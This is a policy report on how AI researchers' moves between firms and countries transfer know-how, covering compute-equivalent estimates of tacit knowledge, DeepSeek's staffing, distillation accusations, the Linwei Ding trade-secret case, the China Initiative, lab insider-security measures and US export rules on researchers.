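The best-known argument that technology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down, is about nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used historical records and designers' recollections to argue that such knowledge is crucial to making these weapons. They argued that if all design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the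 technology.

The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected designing the bomb to be easy once they had enough plutonium or enriched uranium. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too simple. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

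A later American experiment points the other way. The Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information. They succeeded, as Nautilus recounts. But they only had to produce a design on paper, and much of the work at Los Alamos had been turning a design into a working bomb. Knowledge is also only one requirement. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists others, including nuclear material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project.

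AI has a similar gap between design and practice. Anyone can read how a transformer works, but few people have managed a training run on tens of thousands of chips. The comparison is weaker for smaller models, since a student can train one, see it fail and try again the same day. AI knowledge is also unlikely to be lost, because the number of people who have it keeps growing.

### Does know-how move when people change jobs?

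Economists call it "learning by hiring" when a firm gains know-how by taking on people from firms that know more. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that engineers carry tacit know-how from job to job. Much of that research traces engineers through their patents, so it is only a partial guide to AI labs, which keep many of their methods secret instead of patenting them.

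For AI, Li and colleagues used about 535 million employment records to map moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. They tested whether a firm's position in this network predicted its value after accounting for how many AI workers it had. When a firm's centrality in the network rose by one standard deviation, its enterprise value was about 2.3% higher the next year.

This fits the idea that where recruits come from matters, but the data do not show know-how moving with them. A firm's good prospects might both attract experienced people and raise its value. The study includes only moves within the United States, within Europe or within Southeast Asia, so it would not capture a move from California to Beijing or Riyadh.

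The study gives better evidence that past hiring attracts new recruits. Its estimates imply that an American firm with ten times as many past AI recruits as a rival would attract about 11 times as many new ones. In Southeast Asia, it would attract about 17 times as many. For other kinds of workers the figure is about 9 in all three regions, so past hiring helps less with them. Some of the effect may come from lasting differences in pay or reputation between firms.

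Technology companies act as if individual researchers matter. Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, along with part of the team at the start-up Character.ai. In June 2026 Shazeer left for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, left within 48 hours of Shazeer, and Google's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday, Fortune (2026) reported. Investors may have cared less about what the two knew than about who might follow them. In mid-2023 Google DeepMind was hiring about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only about two, according to another Fortune (2026) article.

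#### Weather forecasting in Sweden and Japan

An older case shows how one recruit can change a country's position, and what happens when the know-how arrives before the computers. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes the competition after the Second World War to forecast the weather by computer. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swedish-American meteorologist, had helped start the leading American research group, at Princeton. The Swedish government created a chair for him at Stockholm University, much as Chinese universities now do for AI researchers. He took it and invited former colleagues from the United States and elsewhere to join him, and many came.

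Sweden also built its own computer after the US State Department signalled in 1948 that it would restrict exports. The machine was running by December 1953 and drew heavily on the Princeton design. In 1954 Sweden became the first country to produce real-time computer weather forecasts for three days ahead.

Researchers in Japan also knew how to forecast the weather by computer. A group at Tokyo University began publishing on the subject in 1950, and one of its members spent two years at Princeton. But Japan's weather agency had no suitable computer until 1959, when it began regular computer forecasts. By the early 1960s, almost a dozen of the group's graduate students had left for American universities.

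### How much compute is private know-how worth?

Better methods and data let developers reach the same result with less compute, so a recruit's know-how can be expressed as an amount of compute. If the compute needed for a given result falls *g*-fold each year, and a recruit brings *m* months of progress that the new employer lacks, the know-how has the same effect as multiplying the employer's compute by *g*^(*m*/12).

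With *g* = 3 and *m* = 6, the gain is 3^0.5, or about 1.7. The new employer could use 100 chips for work that used to take about 170.

The value of *g* is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave a best guess of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60, based on how quickly developers find ways to reach an existing capability with less compute. As recently as August 2026, *The Closing Window* gave 3 to 60 as the range of past estimates.

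Humain, a lab with little compute, used about 4,000 chips for ALLaM. If a leading lab has 200,000, the gap is 50-fold. The table applies the earlier numbers to show how six months of private know-how would change that gap.

| Value of *g* | Gain from six months | 4,000 chips would work like | Remaining gap | Know-how needed to close the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 5,700 | 35-fold | 68 months |
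| 3 | 1.7 times | 6,900 | 29-fold | 43 months |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 12,600 | 16-fold | 20 months |
| 50 | 7.1 times | 28,300 | 7-fold | 12 months |

Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, Humain would still be far behind after hiring a researcher with six months of know-how. At the best guess of 10, it would need 20 months of know-how to close the gap, which is more than leading labs seem to have. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. Part of that lag comes from China's shortage of compute, so the American lead in know-how alone is probably shorter.

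The formula also overstates what a recruit brings, because no single person knows everything a lab has learned. Epoch AI thinks much of the measured progress comes from better training data, on which leading companies spend billions of dollars. A recruit can explain how the old employer prepared its data but can't lawfully bring the data, so the new employer would have to pay to produce its own.

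The advantage also fades. If other labs work out half of the six-month lead within three months, the rest is worth a factor of 1.8 at *g* = 10, down from 3.2. A large training run might itself take about three months.

### When the formula fails

Some methods help large labs much more than small ones, but the formula assumes that a method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient with 30 times as much compute. The study estimates that most progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that grow more valuable with scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

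This conclusion rests on small experiments extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger, so the exact figures may be wrong. But if the pattern holds, a recruit from OpenAI could be much less useful to a lab with 4,000 chips than to one with 100,000. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency in a small run and improves it a thousandfold in a very large one.

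The formula fails completely when a method determines whether something works at all. Using trial and error to train a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time with a small early model such as GPT-2, but it became very important for larger ones. A large lab without the method might never get the same result by adding chips, in which case no multiple of its compute equals the missing knowledge. A lab that can only train small models might gain almost nothing from learning the method.

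Such knowledge is hard to keep secret for long, which limits its value. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how several labs built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1, some of them with much less compute. A small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design came fairly close to matching it in seven months, with a model that scored about 80% on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. In both cases, the developers at least knew that a solution existed. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis argues that other developers eventually reproduce every major advance, and that the only uncertainty is how long it takes.

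A recruit can shorten that time by telling colleagues which experiments to skip. This could save a lot of compute, because labs such as MiniMax and Zhipu use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a lab uses 75% of its compute for experiments and 25% for the final run. If a recruit's judgment made half of the experiments unnecessary, the lab could move 37.5% of its compute to the final run, making that run 2.5 times as large.

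Epoch AI still doubts that hiring and copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Researchers also move towards the labs with the most compute, and those labs can copy ideas from open models as easily as anyone else.

### Did DeepSeek need researchers from abroad?

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a lab can get close to the frontier without hiring many people from leading foreign companies. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up everyone credited as an author on its first five main papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. They repeated the search for the Hoover Institution in June 2026 with two more papers, raising the number of authors from 223 to 356.

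The catalogue listed employers or universities for 271 of the 356 authors. Of those, 145 (53.5%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. The core team of 31 people who worked on all seven papers was more international, with only 10 in the China-only group. The 80 authors with some American connection were the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each.

An American connection rarely meant that a DeepSeek author had worked at a frontier lab. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 authors with US links had spent just one year in the United States. Most of the American institutions listed are universities. Google appears once, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear.

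The list also includes a children's hospital, a cancer centre and a fuel-cell company, which are unlikely affiliations for DeepSeek engineers. OpenAlex has probably mixed up some people who share a name. Such mistakes tend to give authors foreign links they never had, so the true share who never left China may be higher than 53.5%. But OpenAlex relies on publications, so it can also miss people who studied or worked abroad without publishing there.

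The study therefore does not show that experienced people are unimportant. DeepSeek's core team has stayed together through all seven papers, which gave it time to develop its own judgment. It did so while DeepSeek paid junior researchers roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. TII's Falcon team, by contrast, broke up within about a year. For a state that wants a strong lab, keeping a good domestic team together may matter more than recruiting a few star researchers.

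### Can distillation replace hiring?

DeepSeek may also have used distillation to learn from American models without hiring the people who made them. In distillation, a lab trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation. The White House made a similar accusation against Chinese firms in April. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu), in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. The advisory lists the models each company targeted and explains how the companies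 disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The Chinese embassy in Washington had denied the earlier accusations and said that Beijing valued intellectual property protection, TechRadar reported.

Few people now dispute that Chinese developers use distillation, but observers disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason", Just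 Security reported.

The technical evidence suggests that distillation is valuable but can't explain everything. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, less than 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. But a small amount of good data can be enough to pass on much of a model's ability. DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to train smaller models to reason like its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for R1, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored only 28.9%.

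Epoch AI cautiously estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Six months of private know-how at *g* = 10 saves about as much. A lab can't simply multiply the two gains, because some estimates of *g* already include the benefits of distillation.

Distillation also has limits that hiring a good researcher does not. It works only on models that a lab can use, so a company can protect its best model by keeping it private. It passes on a model's behaviour without teaching anyone how to train the next one. Strong reasoning models usually need large-scale training by trial and error as well, which takes skilled engineers to set up. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled models may not keep up as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses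 China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

If those American companies succeed in blocking distillation of their models, Chinese labs will have more reason to recruit the people who build them.

### Does AI research by AI make experts less valuable?

AI does a growing share of AI research, which could make individual researchers less or more valuable. Skills that can be learned from published work will probably lose value first. A model that can write training code and explain papers gives a new lab much of what it would once have hired experienced programmers for. If AI can also run experiments cheaply, a lab has less need for someone who remembers which earlier ones failed.

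AI lets a good researcher do more. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of their working days in spring 2025 and about 8% a year later. If one person can direct the work of hundreds of AI agents, a good decision about what to study is worth more and a bad one wastes more compute.

Choosing what to study and judging the results still seem to need people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Models are improving quickly, so this could change soon. Even then, Epoch AI has argued, progress may depend on how well a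 lab can divide research among millions of AI workers and combine their findings. Someone who has learned to do that at a leading company would be worth recruiting.

But that person would need a lot of compute to run the agents, and would have to leave the old employer's unreleased models behind. Leading companies can use their best models to speed up their own research before anyone else has access to them. A state-linked lab that hired one of their research directors would get the director's judgment, but the director would have to work with weaker AI assistants than before.

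## How often does a move involve theft, and how do labs guard against it?

Proven theft is very rare among AI researchers who change employers. One US jury has convicted an engineer of stealing AI secrets to benefit a foreign government. A judge overturned that part of the verdict in August 2026, but the engineer's convictions for ordinary trade-secret theft stand. Courts deal only with thefts that somebody notices and reports, so nobody knows how many others there are.

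Labs can protect files better than they can protect what their staff remember. The surest way to limit what a departing researcher knows is to tell every researcher less, which also slows their work.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer for the data centres where it trains AI models. In spring 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports the government's count of 1,255 documents, or roughly 14,000 pages, transferred over about a year. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026) gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, probably because it counts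 only the confidential material that contained trade secrets.

The files described the chips Google designs for AI, the software that lets those chips communicate, and software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer. The Justice Department did not accuse Ding of taking model weights. The files would be most useful to someone who already had thousands of chips, or the money to build them.

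Meanwhile, around June 2022, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, which Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) names as Rongshu. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

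He also prepared an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* (2025), he wrote that his company's product would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

Google was slow to discover all this. According to the original indictment, from March 2024, a company investigator questioned Ding in December 2023 about some more recent uploads. Ding said he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted any Google information he held outside the company. He resigned later that month. Google learned only after his resignation that he had presented Zhisuan, as its chief executive, to investors in Beijing, and only then found the earlier uploads. On some days that December, while Ding was in China,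 a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office in the United States so that he seemed to be at work.

A jury took three hours to find Ding guilty on all 14 counts in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also repay about $190,000. He was also fined $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), or $25,000 according to Business Today.

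### The difference between theft and economic espionage

US law treats these as separate crimes, and the difference is who the thief means to benefit.

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Section of the US criminal code | 1832 | 1831 |
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent working for it |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
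| Maximum fine per count | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Ding's seven counts | Convictions stand | Judge acquitted him |

Prosecutors can prove economic espionage by showing that someone stole trade secrets knowing or intending that the theft would benefit a foreign state. When Ding's lawyers tried to have the charges dismissed before the trial, Chhabria ruled that section 1831 has "no requirement" that a government sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors also don't have to prove that the thief disclosed the secrets, according to PYMNTS.

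The law also covers theft for an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. Tsinghua University and Humain would probably both qualify, so someone who stole files for either could face espionage charges even if no ministry was involved. DeepSeek would be a harder case because its founder runs it, and a government's power to give a company orders is not the same as controlling it.

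The case against Ding failed on timing. The prosecution told the jury he stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but its evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from autumn 2023. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria found it "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors answered that he had planned to work with the Chinese state from the start, and that he was continuing the same crime when he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. But they had not argued at trial that the download was itself a theft.

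In the acquittal, Judge Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had links to the government. The evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding hoped to make money from the theft, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

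The ruling therefore leaves open what Ding would have done with the files. His lawyers said he never did anything with them. If prosecutors had built their case around the December download, when he was already applying to the Shanghai programme, a jury's espionage verdict might have survived. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors can still appeal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026) reports that Ding is appealing his theft convictions.

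In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on his business contacts Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a start-up investor, and on three related entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The acquittal did not prevent this, because the sanctions law applies to people who take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets, whether or not the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government.

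### Are there other AI cases with a proven state link?

The United States seems to have no standing convictions for AI-related economic espionage. An FBI official called the jury's conviction of Ding the first ever on such charges, but the later acquittal set it aside.

Some other cases are related to AI but lack a proven link to a state. Xiaolang Zhang, a former Apple engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 to stealing self-driving-car secrets before a planned move to XPeng, a private Chinese carmaker. In 2026 prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing secrets from Google and other companies and sending data to places including Iran, according to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The charges are only accusations, and the case concerns phone chips.

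Economic espionage is hard to prove in other industries too. In July 2026 the Justice Department abandoned its case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group, mid-trial and 15 years after the case began. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, by the law firm Sidley, describes how Pangang spent years disputing whether prosecutors had delivered the summons properly.

But prosecutors do sometimes succeed. In 2021 a jury convicted the chemist Xiaorong You of economic espionage for stealing the formulas for coatings inside drink cans. She had planned a company in China with a local partner and sought money for it from the Thousand Talents programme. The plan involved the state from early on, which prosecutors could not show in Ding's case.

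Engineers also steal secrets with no foreign country involved, and a lab that worries only about China would miss them. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on self-driving cars at Google, took trade secrets when he left for Uber. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*), but President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying files before accepting a job at OpenAI.

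### How much theft goes undetected?

The number of convictions is a poor guide to the number of thefts. A company may never notice that an employee has copied its files. If it does notice, it may stay quiet, because a trial would embarrass it and could expose more of its secrets. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023, and that the company had told its staff but not the FBI or the public.

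An absence of convictions can prove little about how often theft occurs. If each theft has a chance *p* of ending in a conviction, the chance that *n* thefts produce no convictions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the earlier estimate of about 60 a year, about 300 researchers would have returned to China from the United States over five years.

- If one theft in ten leads to a conviction, there were probably fewer than about 28 thefts. With 28 or more, the chance of seeing no convictions would be about 5% or less. That would still allow for theft by up to 9% of the returnees.
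- If only one in a hundred does, the same reasoning allows for up to about 298 thefts. Nearly all of the returnees could be thieves, and the court record would look the same.

Nobody thinks the second figure is realistic, but it shows that court records alone can't establish whether theft is negligible or common.

Ding's case gives some reason to suspect that thefts go unnoticed. Google is better at security than most companies, yet about 19 months passed between his first uploads and their discovery, and he had drawn attention to himself by pitching to investors in public. A more careful thief might not have been caught. But his ineptitude also suggests that he was not directed by an intelligence service.

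Ding's case is also hard to count in an estimate of how many *moves* involve theft. He was an engineer rather than a well-known researcher, he copied most of the files long before he resigned, and the FBI arrested him in California. Someone can steal secrets for a foreign employer without ever moving. The great majority of researchers who move are never accused of anything.

### The China Initiative, 2018–2022

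In November 2018, the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a large-scale effort to combat economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but many of the cases turned out to be about paperwork.

The department never published a full list, so journalists at MIT Technology Review compiled one in December 2021. They found 77 cases with about 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that covers trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", mostly allegations that academics had failed to disclose Chinese posts or funding. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

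About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. That low figure is partly misleading, because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, out of reach. But the disclosure cases went badly even when prosecutors had the defendant in court:

- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first of these academics to go on trial. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him. The judge concluded that Hu had been caught in confusing rules and had not set out to deceive the government, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021).
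- Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022.
- A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, of four offences in 2022. The trial judge threw out three of them, and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.
- A jury did convict Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist, of lying about his Chinese post and of tax offences. Nobody accused him of stealing secrets.

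The Justice Department's China Initiative dealt with some serious espionage. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft-engine secrets, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. But officials also prosecuted many people who posed no threat. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had found no sign of bias in prosecutors' decisions, but that the programme's name had helped to create a harmful perception of it.

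That perception affected many scientists who never faced charges. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Upset scientists may have been more likely to respond, but even half of either share would be a lot of scientists.

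The Stanford research centre SCCEI reported in 2024 that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic, tighter visa rules and better jobs in China probably explain some of the increase. AI researchers seem to have been less affected, since only 10 of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed had gone to Chinese institutions by 2025. Still, the initiative was meant to stop knowledge from reaching China, and it very likely led some scientists to take their knowledge there lawfully.

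### How do labs manage personnel risk?

Frontier labs say little about their internal security, partly because details would help a thief. The publicly known measures fall into roughly four groups.

Labs vet candidates by checking their work history, and may ask about outside jobs and investments. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened staff screening because of concerns about Chinese espionage. A check at hiring would not have revealed Ding's involvement with Chinese companies, which began three years after he joined Google. Labs therefore also need staff to declare new outside roles, and a way to check that they do.

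**Limits on access.** *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, recommended storing model weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it would require a second person's approval for some access to weights and limit how fast data could leave its systems. But the company said those protections were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service.

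OpenAI limits what staff know about its projects as well as which files they can open. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues who had been told about it.

When an employee leaves, a company can take back their devices, review their recent downloads and remind them in an exit interview of what they have agreed not to disclose. It can also ask for a signed statement, as Google did with Ding several weeks before he left, though his was false. Such a statement mainly helps afterwards, because someone who has signed one can hardly claim not to have known the rules.

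Labs also guard against theft by cooperating with the government. Google reported Ding to the authorities and testified against him. The White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web. Without such help, a lab has little chance of spotting a foreign intelligence officer among its applicants.

These measures protect model weights much better than tacit knowledge. Two-person approval can stop someone from taking a model's weights, but it doesn't stop them from taking what they know. Of these measures, only OpenAI's approach of telling fewer people about a project addresses tacit knowledge, and the people who work on the project still know all about it.

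### What does tighter security cost?

Secrecy inside a lab slows research. If one team can't find out that another has already tried an idea, it may waste weeks of computing time repeating the experiment. Strict rules also put off researchers who want to publish or talk freely with colleagues, and a competitor with looser rules can offer them that freedom.

Because thieves are rare, even an accurate screening method can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose one of a lab's 1,000 employees intends to steal its secrets, and a screening method flags 90% of thieves and 5% of honest people. It would flag about 51 employees, and 50 of them would be innocent. Those false alarms may be acceptable if the next step is a discreet check of download records, but they are much harder to justify if the people flagged lose access to their work or lose their jobs.

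Singling out people by origin would be far worse. About 42% of the NeurIPS authors working in the United States took their first degree in China. At a lab with a similar mix, a rule based on where people took their first degree would put about 420 of the 1,000 under suspicion, and it would have missed Levandowski.

It could also be illegal. US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with some exceptions for national security. Companies can also misread the export rules, which in some cases require a licence before a foreign employee may see controlled technology. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for turning away refugees and people granted asylum. The company had said the export rules prevented it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025.

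In April 2025 Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Levandowski's prosecution is some evidence against that, and Chhabria later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. But Ding's Chinese-born colleagues might understandably share the judge's doubts.

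Labs can avoid much of this harm by watching for unusual behaviour from anyone with access, such as large uploads to a personal account or use of a badge while its owner is abroad. These signs don't depend on where an employee was born, and watching for them might have let Google catch Ding's uploads more than a year earlier.

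## Can the countries that researchers leave restrict or discourage the move?

Democracies can restrict what departing researchers share and, in a few cases, whom they work for, but they rarely stop anyone from leaving. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects the freedom to leave any country, with limited exceptions for reasons such as national security. No general US law requires an AI researcher to get permission before taking a job in Beijing or Abu Dhabi.

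Governments wrote most of the existing rules for chips and weapons, so the rules fit AI research badly. Good jobs, secure visas and research money probably do more to keep researchers than these rules do, but the United States has recently made its visas less predictable.

### Deemed exports

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. This is called a deemed export. Green-card holders do not count as foreign persons, so a lab may need a licence to show a controlled design to a Chinese employee on a work visa, but not to a Chinese colleague with a green card.

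The rule limits what an employer can share but does not stop the employee from resigning. In its *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, also accepts that people keep knowledge they have already received.

The export rules don't cover published information. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, they also exclude "fundamental research", which covers much academic work because the researchers intend to publish it. The regulation, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, ends this exclusion once a company decides to keep its results private. The rules therefore exempt a NeurIPS paper but not a frontier lab's secret training recipe.

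But even technology that the rules cover often needs no licence. Whether it needs one depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it. The Biden administration put the weights of the most capable closed models on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Even the strict chip controls of October 2022 required no licence for most foreign employees. American companies could freely share the newly controlled technology with Chinese staff in the United States, but needed a licence to share it with staff from Iran, North Korea or Syria.

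The US government can use an "is informed" letter to restrict foreign persons' access to AI models immediately and without public consultation, as Lawfare explained. The Commerce Department did this on 12 June 2026, when it required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order led Anthropic to withdraw both models. Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it ended the order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

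The order's legal basis was weak. Someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code, so this probably doesn't count as a "release" of technology, according to Harvard Law Review. Giving an employee the weights probably does count. A future order limited to weights would be easier to defend in court, but it would mostly affect labs' own foreign researchers, some of whom might then prefer an employer in another country.

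### Rules for "US persons"

A separate rule can require "US persons" to have a licence for their work, even if they bring no American product. US persons are citizens and green-card holders, wherever they are, and anyone physically in the United States.

In October 2022 BIS extended this rule to the development and production of advanced chips in China. Fortune (2022) reported that this was the first time US export controls on China had applied to people as well as organisations, and that it could force hundreds of Chinese-American executives to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. Within days, employers asked US persons at the affected factories to leave, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Just the Facts*.

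Some of them may not have needed to leave. According to the National Law Review, BIS explained later that month that the rule did not cover clerical staff, or development work with no direct link to supplying or servicing particular items for the factories. The rule covers shipping, transferring and servicing such items, and helping others to ship or transfer them, but it does not ban employment itself.

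An older part of the same regulation does cover employment. It requires US persons to get a licence for any "contract, service, or employment" that they know may help certain weapons programmes, or military intelligence in countries including China and Russia. BIS normally refuses applications to help military intelligence, according to PocketLaw's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*.

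BIS has already applied this part to AI. Under its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US person may need a licence to take a job that helps train AI models for an organisation headquartered in China, but only if the person knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An American who trains a model to read satellite images for Chinese military intelligence would need a licence, but one who improves a chatbot at a Beijing institute normally would not.

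The US government could try to extend the rule to all frontier-model work in China. In 2022 it justified the chip restrictions partly by arguing that advanced chips help weapons designers, and in the 2025 statement it made a similar argument about training AI models. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls* (2024) also proposed covering US persons' support for a wider range of foreign military and intelligence bodies.

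Work on AI would be much harder to regulate in this way than work on chip production. Chips are made in known factories with specialised machines, whereas an AI researcher can give useful advice in a video call, and much of the code is public. A broader ban on training any large model would probably also face a legal challenge, because Congress has authorised controls on Americans' work for specific purposes, such as foreign weapons programmes and intelligence services.

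It would not affect many people either, since only about 50 researchers in the Carnegie sample had an American first degree and worked in China. Some researchers with Chinese first degrees also hold US passports or green cards, so the number of US persons could be higher, but nobody has published a count.

### Talent programmes and federal grants

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars researchers from working on federally funded projects while they belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". Researchers have to certify that they do not belong to one.

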